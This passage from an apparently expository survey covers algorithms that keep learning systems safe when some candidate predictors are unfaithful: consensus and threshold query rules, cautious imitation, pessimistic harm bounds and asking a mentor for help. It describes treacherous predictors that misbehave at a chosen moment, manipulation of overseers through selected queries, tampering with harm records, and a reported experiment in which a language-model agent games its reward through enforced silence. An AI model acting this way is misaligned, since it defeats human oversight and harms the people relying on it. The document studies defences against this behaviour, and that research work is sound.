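This method assumes realizability, meaning that the pool contains a faithful predictor. If it doesn't, the queries may eventually remove every candidate, which shows the developer that the assumption was false. But the process may also leave one flawed candidate. With no other candidate to compare it with, the method then answers every later question without a query. Li and colleagues require the limit on queries to hold even when the true rule is outside the pool, although the answers may then be wrong. A fall in the number of queries is therefore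 not evidence that the remaining candidates are right.

### A pool that needs a query for every candidate

Christiano gave an example in which any safe rule needs about as many queries as there are candidates. It has N candidates, only one of which is right, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all N − 1 bad candidates make the same catastrophic prediction. On each of the others, a different bad candidate predicts that the correct action would be catastrophic, and all the rest are right. Nobody knows in advance which decision is the dangerous one.

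Every decision then looks the same, with one candidate disagreeing with all the others. With 1,024 candidates, the lone dissenter is wrong on 1,023 decisions and is the faithful predictor on the remaining one. A hospital that queried a random half of the decisions and followed the majority on the rest would have a roughly even chance of catastrophe. Cohen replied that the decisions are not perfectly symmetrical, since earlier queries will have removed some of the bad candidates, but he accepted the conclusion. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/δ.

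Christiano called the bad candidates in this example "pretty weird" and suspected that there are not many like them. A developer who wants a better guarantee has to assume that he is right or accept some mistakes.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Allowing a learner one mistake can greatly reduce how often it must answer "I don't know". Suppose each of 1,024 candidates answers "yes" to a different number and "no" to all the others. A learner that may never be wrong could have to answer "I don't know" 1,023 times. If one mistake is allowed, the learner can guess "no" every time until a mistake reveals the right candidate. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses this example to motivate a rule that works for any finite pool.

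With one mistake allowed and N = 1,024 candidates, the basic version of their rule uses a threshold of √N, or 32. If fewer than 32 candidates are in the minority, the system gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it answers "I don't know" and receives the true answer, which removes at least 32 candidates, so this can happen at most 32 times before the mistake. If the majority's answer is wrong, only the minority survives, and the consensus rule needs fewer than 32 further queries for the remaining candidates. The total number of queries stays below 64, and adjusting the threshold as the pool shrinks reduces it to √(2N), or about 45.

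Sayedi and colleagues relate this to a puzzle in which someone with two identical eggs must find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, the only safe method is to go up one floor at a time, just as the consensus rule removes one candidate at a time. With two eggs, the person can take larger steps until the first one breaks. A building of 1,024 floors then requires about 45 drops.

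If the developer allows k mistakes, the limit on queries becomes (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)). For 1,024 candidates, that is about 30 queries with two mistakes allowed, 23 with three and 20 with four. If ten mistakes are allowed, the system needs no queries because it can use a majority vote.

The hospital could not safely use this rule, because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the pool has shrunk to the faithful predictor and the 16 unfaithful ones before the system has made its one permitted mistake. If only the faithful predictor rejects a dangerous prescription, the minority has fewer than 32 members, so the system gives the harmful answer. Sayedi and colleagues also assume that the learner sees the truth after every answer, while a KWIK learner sees it only after a query. A hospital that approves a prescription may never find out what the pharmacist would have said.

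### Kosoy's threshold rule

Kosoy's proposal, which she sketched in reply to Christiano, allows for all the unfaithful candidates giving the same answer. For each question, the system adds up the prior weight of the remaining candidates on each side. It answers if one side outweighs the other by more than ε, or if all the remaining candidates agree. Otherwise it queries. In the hospital example, the system answers "safe" if 521 candidates predict "safe" and 503 predict "unsafe", because the margin of 18 exceeds 16. If the split is 520 to 504, the margin is exactly 16, so the system calls the pharmacist.

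Cohen explained why the margin protects against unfaithful candidates. Their total weight is at most ε, so removing them all could take at most ε from the winning side, which would still be ahead. The system therefore gives the same answer it would give without them. If the other side is empty, the answer is unanimous and therefore correct.

The rule makes few queries because it queries the truth only when the two sides are within 16 candidates of each other, so each query removes nearly half of a large pool. At worst, ten queries take the pool from 1,024 to 520, then to 268, 142, 79, 47, 31, 23, 19, 17 and 16. Once 18 or fewer candidates remain, no divided vote can have a margin above 16, and the rule is the same as the consensus rule. Each query may then remove only one candidate, so getting from 16 down to 1 can take another 15 queries, which makes the exact maximum 25.

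Kosoy's general estimate is on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. In the example, this gives 6 + 16 = 22 before constant factors. The logarithm covers the period when each query roughly halves the pool. The second term covers the end, when the remaining weight is about ε. Every candidate weighs at least δ, so at most about ε/δ candidates are left to remove.

No rule can avoid the ε/δ term without further assumptions. Christiano's example works as well with 17 candidates as with 1,024, and a pool of one faithful predictor and 16 unfaithful ones may need 16 queries. But ε/δ is an upper limit that assumes many unfaithful candidates with little weight each. A single unfaithful candidate with 16 times the weight of the faithful one takes only one query to remove.

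| Rule, with 1,024 candidates | Wrong answers | Queries | When the system must learn the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | At most 10, up to 4 of them harmful | None | After every answer |
| Consensus rule | None | At most 1,023 | After each query |
| Sayedi and colleagues, one mistake allowed | At most 1, possibly harmful | About 45 | After every answer |
| Kosoy's threshold rule | No harmful ones, but no limit on ordinary ones | At most 25 | After each query |

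The threshold rule can be wrong about ordinary prescriptions, because a large enough majority of honest candidates may be mistaken. If 600 candidates make the same error about a common skin cream, the system repeats it every time someone prescribes the cream, and nothing corrects it because no query takes place. If the hospital learned the truth after each answer, the margin would limit such mistakes to five, because each one would remove more than half of the pool.

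Christiano agreed that the rule resolves the question of how many queries are needed when the predictors are Bayesian and the human does not answer at random. He still doubted whether ε/δ is small in practice, whether running so many candidates is feasible, and whether it is always safe to wait for an answer.

### What the threshold rule assumes

Kosoy assumes the developer knows δ, which the system uses as a cut-off at the start. If the developer sets δ at 1/1,024 but the faithful predictor has weight 1/2,000, the system discards it before the first question, and the later votes may not reveal the mistake.

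The developer must also know ε, and setting it too low is much worse than setting it too high. Suppose the pool contains 40 unfaithful candidates, but the developer still uses a margin of 16. If 500 of the other candidates answer "unsafe" and 484 answer "safe", the 40 can raise the total for "safe" to 524, a lead of 24. That exceeds the margin, so the system answers "safe" even though most of the other candidates answered "unsafe". If the developer had instead allowed for 100 unfaithful candidates when there were only 16, the estimated number of queries would have risen from 22 to about 103, which would have cost roughly $1,600 more. If the developer sets ε at 1 or more, the system answers only when the candidates are unanimous, so the threshold rule becomes the consensus rule.

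Kosoy's assumption that any predictor built only from candidates that are not malign is safe is harder to judge. She called it plausible and wanted a formal justification. The hospital example makes it true by stipulating that the 1,007 mistaken candidates never err where the harm would be great. In a real pool, hundreds of candidates with no hidden purpose might learn the same shortcut from the same data and approve the same dangerous combination of drugs. The margin protects against this only if the developer counts all of them in ε, which might then be close to 1/2. Separately trained models often make the same errors, so this assumption looks to me like the weakest part of the scheme.

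Another comment in the same discussion warns that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless candidate. For example, one majority might approve a blood thinner on Monday, and on Tuesday a different majority might approve a painkiller that interacts with it, although no honest candidate would have approved both. The comment suggests assuming instead that any dangerous strategy is complex relative to the demonstrator, meaning even a program with access to the demonstrator's behaviour would need many extra bits to produce it. Nobody in the discussion proves a limit on queries from that assumption.

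The rule also assumes that each question has one right answer. Often several are acceptable, as when a pharmacist would accept either of two doses. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies candidates that give a set of permissible answers to each question. The learner also predicts a set, and it makes a mistake if its set omits the answer that occurs or includes one that the true candidate forbids.

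This change removes the logarithmic limit on mistakes that makes majority voting attractive. In one of Kosoy's examples, each candidate allows only one answer to a particular question, different for each candidate, and two answers to every other question. If the learner predicts that only one answer is allowed, it can be wrong, and the error rules out only one candidate. Predicting that both are allowed can also be wrong, and the answer the learner sees may not reveal the error. With 1,024 candidates, the number of mistakes can reach 1,023 instead of 10. The paper does not cover queries or unfaithful candidates, and it too assumes realizability, but it suggests that the favourable numbers for yes-or-no questions may not hold for open-ended ones.

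### Choosing which questions to ask

All these rules take questions as they come, but a system that chooses its questions can need far fewer queries. Suppose each of the 1,024 candidates approves a drug up to a different maximum dose, from 0 to 1,023 milligrams, and the true maximum is 0. If the prescriptions arrive in descending order of dose, starting at 1,023, each query removes one candidate and the consensus rule needs 1,023 queries. A system that could choose would ask about 512 milligrams first and finish after ten queries, halving the remaining candidates with each query.

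In his open theoretical question, Christiano proposed a method for an explicit list: ask about the most disputed question each day. This limits the number of bad days. Suppose the system follows the majority and gives a bad answer. The faithful predictor was then in the minority, so that minority had a weight of at least δ. The most disputed question had a minority at least as large, so asking about it removed at least δ of the weight. If δ is 1/1,024, there can be at most 1,023 bad days, however many questions the system answers each day.

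His companion post, *Active learning for opaque predictors*, argues for querying the truth early. If an adversarial candidate differs from the intended one in only a few carefully chosen situations, the aim is to find one of those situations before the system has made many decisions.

Taylor warned that if the system searches for disagreements and shows them to a person, an unfaithful predictor can influence what the person sees. It only has to disagree on a question that is harmful to read, such as a text written to manipulate the reader. *Reliable prediction* notes that even without an adversary, active learning tends to pick strange questions that teach the learner little. One remedy is to draw the questions from a realistic model of what people ask.

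Taylor's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* avoids the search. The system handles each question before it receives the next. It scores the predictors against the human's answers and queries the human when those with good records disagree significantly. An unfaithful predictor can still agree with the others until a particular question comes up. But a question that comes up in ordinary use is unlikely to be dangerous to ask, provided the rest of the system is sound.

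The scheme can be slow to remove an unfaithful candidate, which may stay in the pool for years until a question arises on which it disagrees with the others. Under the consensus rule this delay does no harm in itself, because the system queries the truth as soon as the candidate disagrees. Looking for disagreements in advance is still useful, because the query might otherwise come at a bad time.

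For that purpose, Taylor allows a weak search. The system predicts which questions are likely to come up and looks among them for one that the predictors dispute. It must not examine the predictors' internals or search a huge number of possibilities, so the chosen question carries little information from the predictors to the human. If the system picks the most disputed of 1,000 likely prescriptions, that choice conveys at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A free search over all texts of 200 characters, with 26 letters and a space, could convey about 950 bits, which is enough for a message.

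A weak search may not be enough when there are very many possible questions. Christiano described a harder version of his problem, with a separate prediction for every string of up to 100 bits, or more than 10³⁰ predictions. In his example, a person estimates how many 100-bit prime numbers there are by asking the system how many begin with 0 and how many begin with 1. Each of those answers is estimated from longer prefixes in the same way, so one bad prediction about a long prefix can make the final estimate wrong. Checking 1,000 of these questions would almost certainly miss the bad prediction, and a search powerful enough to find it would bring back the danger that Taylor wanted to avoid.

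### Disagreement when waiting is harmful

When there is no time for a query, the system may still have a safe default. If a car's candidates disagree, it can often slow down, which is acceptable whichever candidate is right. But if a patient's heart has stopped and the candidates disagree about an injection, either giving or withholding it may be fatal. An unfaithful candidate that can detect such moments could time its one disagreement for the worst of them. With the threshold rule, the hospital would face at most 25 such interruptions, which may still be too many.

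A developer can try to resolve the candidates' disagreements before deployment. *Online Learning 2* describes an idea of Taylor's in which the system first goes through an exploration phase, where it may choose catastrophic actions because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers evaluate them without carrying them out. For the hospital, this would mean running the whole pool on simulated emergencies and asking the pharmacist about every disagreement. This removes candidates that err in the simulated cases, but not those that err only in an emergency nobody thought to simulate.

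A system can also act at once and get the true answer later. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, a system predicts the feedback a person would give on each decision and acts on that prediction. With a small probability, such as 0.001 percent, it also consults the person, who may reply long after the decision. At 100,000 decisions a day, that is about one consultation a day. This removes the delay, but when the candidates disagree, they also disagree about what the person would say. The system then has to choose which prediction to act on, so it loses the protection of the consensus rule.

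The hospital can still limit its mistakes by acting on the majority's answer. If it learns the truth about each disputed case before making the next decision, it makes at most ten mistakes. If it makes 50 decisions before learning the truth about any of them, it can be wrong 50 times before the pool shrinks, and the limit rises to 500.

Christiano also worried that many systems might stop at the same moment. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same pool, and a new epidemic brings prescriptions unlike any in the data. All 500 might call the same pharmacist within an hour. At three minutes a call, answering everyone would take 25 hours. The hospitals could shorten the wait by sharing each answer, discarding the candidates that got it wrong, and rechecking the waiting prescriptions before the next call. Under the threshold rule, 25 answers would end all the disputes in 75 minutes. Under the consensus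 rule, it could still take 25 hours, since each of the 500 disputed prescriptions might need its own answer.

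## Acting safely when the truth is probabilistic

So far the pharmacist has always given the same answer to the same question, but people who make the same decision many times rarely do. Suppose that for a certain kind of frail patient she chooses the full dose 70 percent of the time and half the dose 30 percent of the time, and that either is acceptable. A faithful predictor then assigns a probability of 0.7 to the full dose and 0.3 to the half dose, but it cannot determine which one she will choose on a given day.

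A rule that discards candidates at their first error would soon discard the faithful predictor. If an error means that the less likely answer came up, the faithful predictor has a probability of only 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, of being kept after 20 questions whose more likely answer has probability 0.7. An answer rules out a candidate only if the candidate gave it probability 0. Any other answer shifts the posterior weights, often by very little. If a rival gives the full dose a probability of 0.6, each answer from the pharmacist provides on average 0.031 bits of evidence against it. At that rate, it takes about 320 queries to multiply the faithful predictor's weight relative to the rival's by 1,000, whereas one disagreement would be enough to rule out the rival if the answers were fixed.

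The aim also has to change. A pharmacist would not always answer the same question the same way, so no system can match every answer she gives. It can still try to ensure that nothing bad becomes much more likely than if she made all the decisions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives an algorithm for this. In earlier theory, an imitator practised in episodes that restart, so the damage from a mistake did not carry over to the next episode. The imitator in this paper never restarts. It begins with no data and learns while it acts, and any of its actions may change everything that happens afterwards.

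### One step of the cautious imitator

Each candidate gives a probability to every action the demonstrator might take. At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Update the weights. After a query, apply Bayes' rule to the candidates' weights. Actions that the system chose itself leave the weights alone, because they are not evidence about the demonstrator.
2. Form the top set. Rank the candidates by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1.
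3. Give each action the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives it.
4. Query with the probability left over, which Cohen and colleagues call θ, and do what the demonstrator says.

Suppose the hospital has three candidates for the frail patient, and α is 0.03.

| Candidate | Posterior weight | Full dose | Half dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
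| C | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A and B are in the top set, B because 0.28 is more than 0.03 × 0.98. C is not, because 0.02 is less than 0.03 × 1. The lower of the probabilities that A and B give is 0.6 for the full dose and 0.1 for half the dose. The system therefore chooses the full dose by itself with probability 0.6, chooses half the dose by itself with probability 0.1, and calls the pharmacist with probability 0.3.

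If the system calls the pharmacist and she chooses half the dose, the weights become 0.07, 0.112 and 0.019, or about 0.35, 0.56 and 0.09 after rescaling. C is now above the threshold and re-enters the top set. For the next such patient, the lowest probabilities are 0.05 and 0.1, so the system calls the pharmacist with the remaining probability, 0.85, which is much higher than before her surprising answer.

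If every candidate gives only the probabilities 0 and 1, the lowest probability is 1 when the top set agrees and 0 otherwise, so taking the minimum reduces to the consensus rule. The minimum also keeps that rule's main protection. An unfaithful candidate in the top set can lower an action's probability, which leads to more queries, but it cannot raise it above the probability the faithful candidate gives it. A weighted average of the candidates would not have this property.

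### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the pool contains the faithful candidate. The pool may be infinite, as long as it is countable and each member has a positive prior weight. Here, w is the prior weight of the faithful candidate and |A| is the number of possible actions.

Theorem 2 concerns safety:

P(the faithful candidate is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

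If w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, the faithful candidate stays in the top set forever with probability at least 99 percent. The guarantee is useful only if α is well below w. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude lower, but they give no general advice on how to estimate w, which the developer has to do first.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the underlying fact by comparing it to a share price. The price is 1 divided by the posterior weight of the faithful candidate. When the data come from that candidate, the price never rises on average. The probability that it ever reaches 100 times its starting value is therefore at most 1/100, since otherwise an investor could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling at that point. So the probability that the posterior weight ever falls to a hundredth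 of the prior weight is also at most 1/100. A candidate with a weight of at least α is always in the top set, because the combined weight of any group of candidates is at most 1. Replacing 100 with w/α, where w is the faithful candidate's prior weight, gives Theorem 2. The theorem covers the system's whole life, so a run of unlikely answers will probably never let unfaithful candidates push the faithful one out of the top set.

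Theorem 1 limits the queries:

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Because the sum over infinitely many steps is finite, the probability of a query must shrink toward zero. But the theorem bounds only the sum of the cubes of these probabilities, so the total number of queries may still be infinite. If θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, yet the system would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

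The powers in the formula come from the proof. Cohen and colleagues show that a weighted average of the n leading candidates has a total squared error of at most 6/w + 3. The averages for n and n − 1 candidates differ only by the nth candidate, so if both are nearly right, the nth must be nearly right too. But if the nth makes up only a fraction α of the average, its squared error could be about 1/α² times as large. The top set can have up to 1/α members, which adds the third factor of 1/α. Two of the three powers of θ come from squared disagreement, and the third arises because the system learns about the demonstrator only when it queries, which happens with probability θ.

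Since α has to be smaller than w, the limit grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w. Christiano's example, with a different bad candidate for each decision, needs queries in proportion to 1/w. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two, but nobody knows where, and Cohen and colleagues say they may have missed a better bound. They also suggest starting with a period in which the system queries at every step. The faithful candidate's weight roughly doubles with each query if about half the candidates disagree with it each time, but hardly changes if only one does, as in Christiano's example.

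Theorem 5 is about events rather than single actions, and it also assumes fairness, which means that the environment and the demonstrator may respond to what happened, but not to whether the system or the demonstrator chose each action. A hospital would break this assumption if the pharmacist grew careless because the system had handled the last thousand cases well.

Let B be any event within the first t steps, such as a patient's death from a drug interaction, and let p be its probability if the pharmacist made every decision. Let s be the right-hand side of Theorem 1. Then

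P(B happens and the faithful candidate stays in the top set) ≤ t²s / [ln(t²s/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³

If an event would be unlikely enough with the pharmacist in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. Adding the α/w from Theorem 2 gives a bound on the total probability of B. The theorem holds no matter how bad B is, whereas earlier results assumed a maximum loss.

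While the faithful candidate is in the top set, the system's own probability for an action is at most the demonstrator's, and queries add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability. Each action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator. In the example, if B is faithful, the patient gets the full dose with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, exactly 1.3 times the pharmacist's 0.6. These factors multiply from step to step. If θ never exceeds 0.0001 during 1,000 decisions, any event becomes at most 10.5 percent more likely. Early on, when θ is large, the product grows so fast that it barely limits the probability of events that are merely rare. An event that the demonstrator would never cause still has probability zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

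### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on an invented travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. For each request, she answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She answers partly at random because clients like variety. For each client and question, her probability of saying "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, and the pool contains all 3¹² = 531,441 combinations.

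A client leaves when the recommendations clearly do not fit, meaning that another set of four probabilities explains them more than 100 times as well as the right one. A client who always wants a star leaves after one recommendation without it. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator ran for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, and no client ever left. Requests arrive at three steps in eight on average, so the employee handled about 4 percent of the roughly 12,300 requests in each run.

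Applying the theorems requires w, the faithful candidate's prior weight. In the posterior weights that Cohen and colleagues print for one run, the three possible values for one question have weights in the proportions 1, (2/3)⁴⁴ and (1/3)⁴⁴. Forty-four "yes" answers in a row would produce these proportions from equal prior weights, so the prior was evidently uniform and w is 1/531,441. By Theorem 2, the probability that the faithful candidate ever leaves the top set is at most 10⁻¹⁴ × 531,441, or about 5 in a billion. The employee never recommends a restaurant without a star to the client who insists on one, so the probability that the imitator ever does is no higher than that.

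Theorem 1 gives a much weaker result. There are 17 possible actions, the 16 combinations of answers and doing nothing, so the limit on the sum of cubed probabilities is 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12), or about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Over 32,768 steps that sum can't exceed 32,768, so the limit would begin to rule something out only after more than 10⁵⁰ steps. In terms of queries, the theorem allows up to 6 × 10¹⁹ in a run of 32,768 steps. Theorem 5 has the same problem because it contains s. For a run of this length, its limit falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the employee is less than about 1 in 10^(2.7 × 10¹⁹). A client can also leave after a run of recommendations that are each possible but too often wrong, and the theorem offers no useful protection against that.

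The bound shows that queries eventually become rare for any demonstrator in the pool and any environment, but it is too loose for a hospital to use in deciding how many pharmacists to employ. It also doesn't show that the algorithm is inefficient, since the travel agency needed only 487 queries. Part of the gap between the bound and that count arises because the proof allows for 1/α = 10¹⁴ candidates in the top set, when the pool has only half a million. Correcting for that still leaves about 10⁴².

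The small α leads to more queries in the experiment too. After 1,000 steps of the same run, the true candidate gave one combination of answers for the second client a probability of 0.222. Another candidate still in the top set gave it 0.111, so the imitator used 0.111 and assigned the difference to querying.

The number of queries in the experiment is encouraging, but the experiment tested an easy case. The pool was built to contain the true candidate, and every candidate behaved the same way throughout, so none could behave well at first and then misbehave at a chosen moment. No client left in any of the 20 runs, but the true share of runs in which one leaves could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

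### Bounding harm by the most pessimistic hypothesis

A system that makes its own plans can't always rely on imitation, because it may propose actions that no demonstrator has ever considered. Bengio and colleagues use a top set to judge whether such an action would do harm. Their candidates are hypotheses about the world, which they call theories. Each theory gives a probability of harm for any proposed action, and the system rejects the action if any theory in the top set gives too high a probability.

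The theories are like a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which one. If the committee votes, the member who is right may lose, but if it always acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate, the true probability of harm can't be higher than that estimate. But one absurdly fearful member could then block everything, so a member's opinion should count only if the evidence makes it credible.

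Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and they give a new drug combination a probability of harm of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.4. The weighted average is 0.0067, so a system that uses the average and allows up to a 1 percent probability of harm would approve the combination. If the system instead uses the highest estimate in the top set, with α at 0.005, all three theories are in the set, the highest estimate is 0.4, and the system refuses. As in Theorem 2, if α is below f times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − f, the highest estimate in the top set is at least the true probability of harm at every step and for every proposed action, even if the kind of data changes over time.

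When the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, a simpler rule is enough. The system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm under that theory, then acts on the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.004, so the system again uses the third theory's estimate. After enough data, the estimate chosen this way is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and it doesn't cover a system whose actions affect what it sees next, because that system's observations aren't independent draws.

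Bengio and colleagues tried both rules on a game with ten levers. Pulling a lever gives a random reward whose average depends on a hidden string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 theories. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the player's goal conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 games of at most 25 steps for each setting. With a very small α, the system rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With an α near 1, it rejected few actions and there were many explosions. For values in between, the rule that uses α did about as well as the plain weighted average, sometimes slightly better or worse.

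With a prior weight of 1/1,024 on the true theory, the guarantee applies only if α is below about 0.001, and at such values the rule hardly lets the system act. At larger values, the highest estimate still exceeded the true probability of harm in most cases, even though the guarantee no longer applied. But when the true probability of harm was 0.5, the estimate was usually too low if α was large. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, so it is weak evidence about the cases that matter most.

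Another difficulty is that the data contain only recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish a theory that predicts when harm occurs from one that predicts when someone records it. If the records ever become false, the evidence favors the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α will probably keep both theories in the top set until the first false record. The system can therefore block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the correct theory counts tampering as harm, but it may not be able to block later attempts.

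How to limit excessive caution remains an open problem, and one suggestion is to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behavior. Another open problem is how to correct for errors when a neural network estimates these probabilities, because an agent that seeks high reward might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

A system that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 at each step has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore score a system by the product of these probabilities over T steps. The system may query a mentor, the counterpart of the demonstrator. The system's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. They want both the total regret and the share of steps with a query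 to approach 0 as T grows.

They decide when to query by assuming that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance d apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other adds at most L × d to the risk, for some fixed number L. They call this assumption local generalization, and they use it instead of Bayesian weights because the weights are often too hard to compute. The system never observes the risk itself, because in practice one learns only whether a catastrophe happened.

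This assumption alone is not enough. In one example, situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss has decided which of two actions is safe in each section. The wrong action carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe in the middle of a section, falling to zero at the edges. A system that acts a million times but has queried the mentor in only a tenth of the sections has to guess in the rest. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the regret of any system whose share of queries shrinks to zero approaches 1.

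The example works because the mentor might follow any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies, with no pattern among them. The positive result again assumes realizability, meaning that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class, and it also requires that class to be simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the best learner might have to make when an adversary chooses the questions. For 1,024 candidates, this is at most 10, the same as the limit for majority voting. A finite VC dimension, a weaker measure of complexity, is also enough if the situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated.

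The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to propose actions. The method improves through occasional random queries to the mentor, which limits the number of mistakes. Before acting, the algorithm looks for an earlier query where the mentor took the proposed action in a similar situation. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor, which limits how much each mistake can add to the risk. With L = 0.5 and a maximum distance of 0.001, 20 mistakes add at most 20 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 1 percent, to the total risk.

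How well this works depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Apart from constants and logarithms, over T steps the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps in one dimension, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 queries. In ten dimensions, they give a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 queries, and halving that regret would take about two million times as many steps. A prescription probably depends on more than ten facts about the patient, so the result proves that safe learning is possible in principle but doesn't make it practical for the hospital.

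A system can also avoid catastrophe without being useful. In what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the system can't tell beforehand which is which. Many theoretical results avoid the problem by judging a system only on how it acts in the situations it reaches. A vehicle that crashes can then count as successful if it acts as well as possible after the crash. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, instead compare the system's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. They prove that the average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the system queries the mentor both approach 0, even with infinitely many possible situations and no resets. Earlier guarantees of this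 kind required a finite number of situations, so that the system could eventually query in every one.

The proof builds on the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe. Because the system never observes the risks, its behavior can't depend on them, and its guarantee holds for every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalization. Risk can therefore be defined afterwards, as the probability of moving into states that the mentor would have avoided.

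Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study the problem without a mentor. At each step, the system either abstains, which earns exactly 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The policy is known to do well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes only gradually with distance from there. Abstaining teaches the system nothing. Suppose it faces 1,000 situations, all at distance 1,000 from the familiar one, and the reward may fall by 1 for each unit of distance. Acting even once loses 999 if the policy is bad there, while never acting misses a total gain of 1,000 if the policy is good. No algorithm can guarantee a good result in both cases.

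Liaw and Plaut also show that acting on the first step regardless of the situation can make the expected loss infinite. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where the evidence has not already shown that acting is harmful. The region grows with the planned number of steps. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average shortfall approaches 0, although the guarantee again weakens rapidly as dimensions are added. All of this assumes that abstaining is safe, which is false when a patient's heart has stopped.

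### Keeping a reward-seeking agent close to the demonstrator

The cautious imitator can also restrain a system that is more capable than the demonstrator. Developers often train a language model to earn high reward while penalizing its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base policy, usually a model that imitates human text. If the trained model always takes an action that the base policy would take with probability b, the penalty for that step is ln(1/b) nats, which is 2.3 when b is 0.1 and infinite when b is 0.

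*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty is weak when the base policy only imitates a person. An imitator that reasons carefully can't be certain what the person would never do, so it gives such actions a small probability. If that probability is 1/1,000, the penalty for taking the action is 6.9 nats, whereas it would be infinite if measured against the person's actual policy.

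For an idealized imitator with a simplicity prior, they prove that more human data hardly helps. The reason is again a short treacherous insertion, which makes a program imitate people until some event happens for the first time and then pursue reward. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the agent can switch to pursuing reward for a total penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however many years of human behavior the imitator has seen. Simple events that have never happened before become scarcer as data accumulate, but extremely slowly.

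The researchers looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an openly available language model. It served as the base policy for an agent playing a teacher, who earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the agent used most of it early on to establish a pattern in which teacher and student said nothing. After that, silence used little of the budget, because the base model now predicted it. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. A budget of 10 nats should allow behavior that occurs in about 1 in 22,000 human conversations, and the researchers consider it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 teachers would answer an unhappy student with repeated silence. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons.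 The experiment doesn't test the theorem itself, since Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

Using the cautious imitator as the base policy closes this gap in theory. As long as the faithful candidate is in the top set, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The penalty is then at least as large as it would be against the demonstrator, so every policy within the budget is at least as close to her as the developer intended. If A is the faithful one of the three candidates for the frail patient, an agent that always chose half the dose should get a penalty of 2.3 nats. Against a weighted average of the candidates, which gives half the dose a probability of 0.201, the penalty would be only 1.6 nats. Against the cautious imitator, it is the full 2.3. If B is faithful, the correct penalty is 0.9 nats, but the penalty against the cautious imitator is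 still 2.3.

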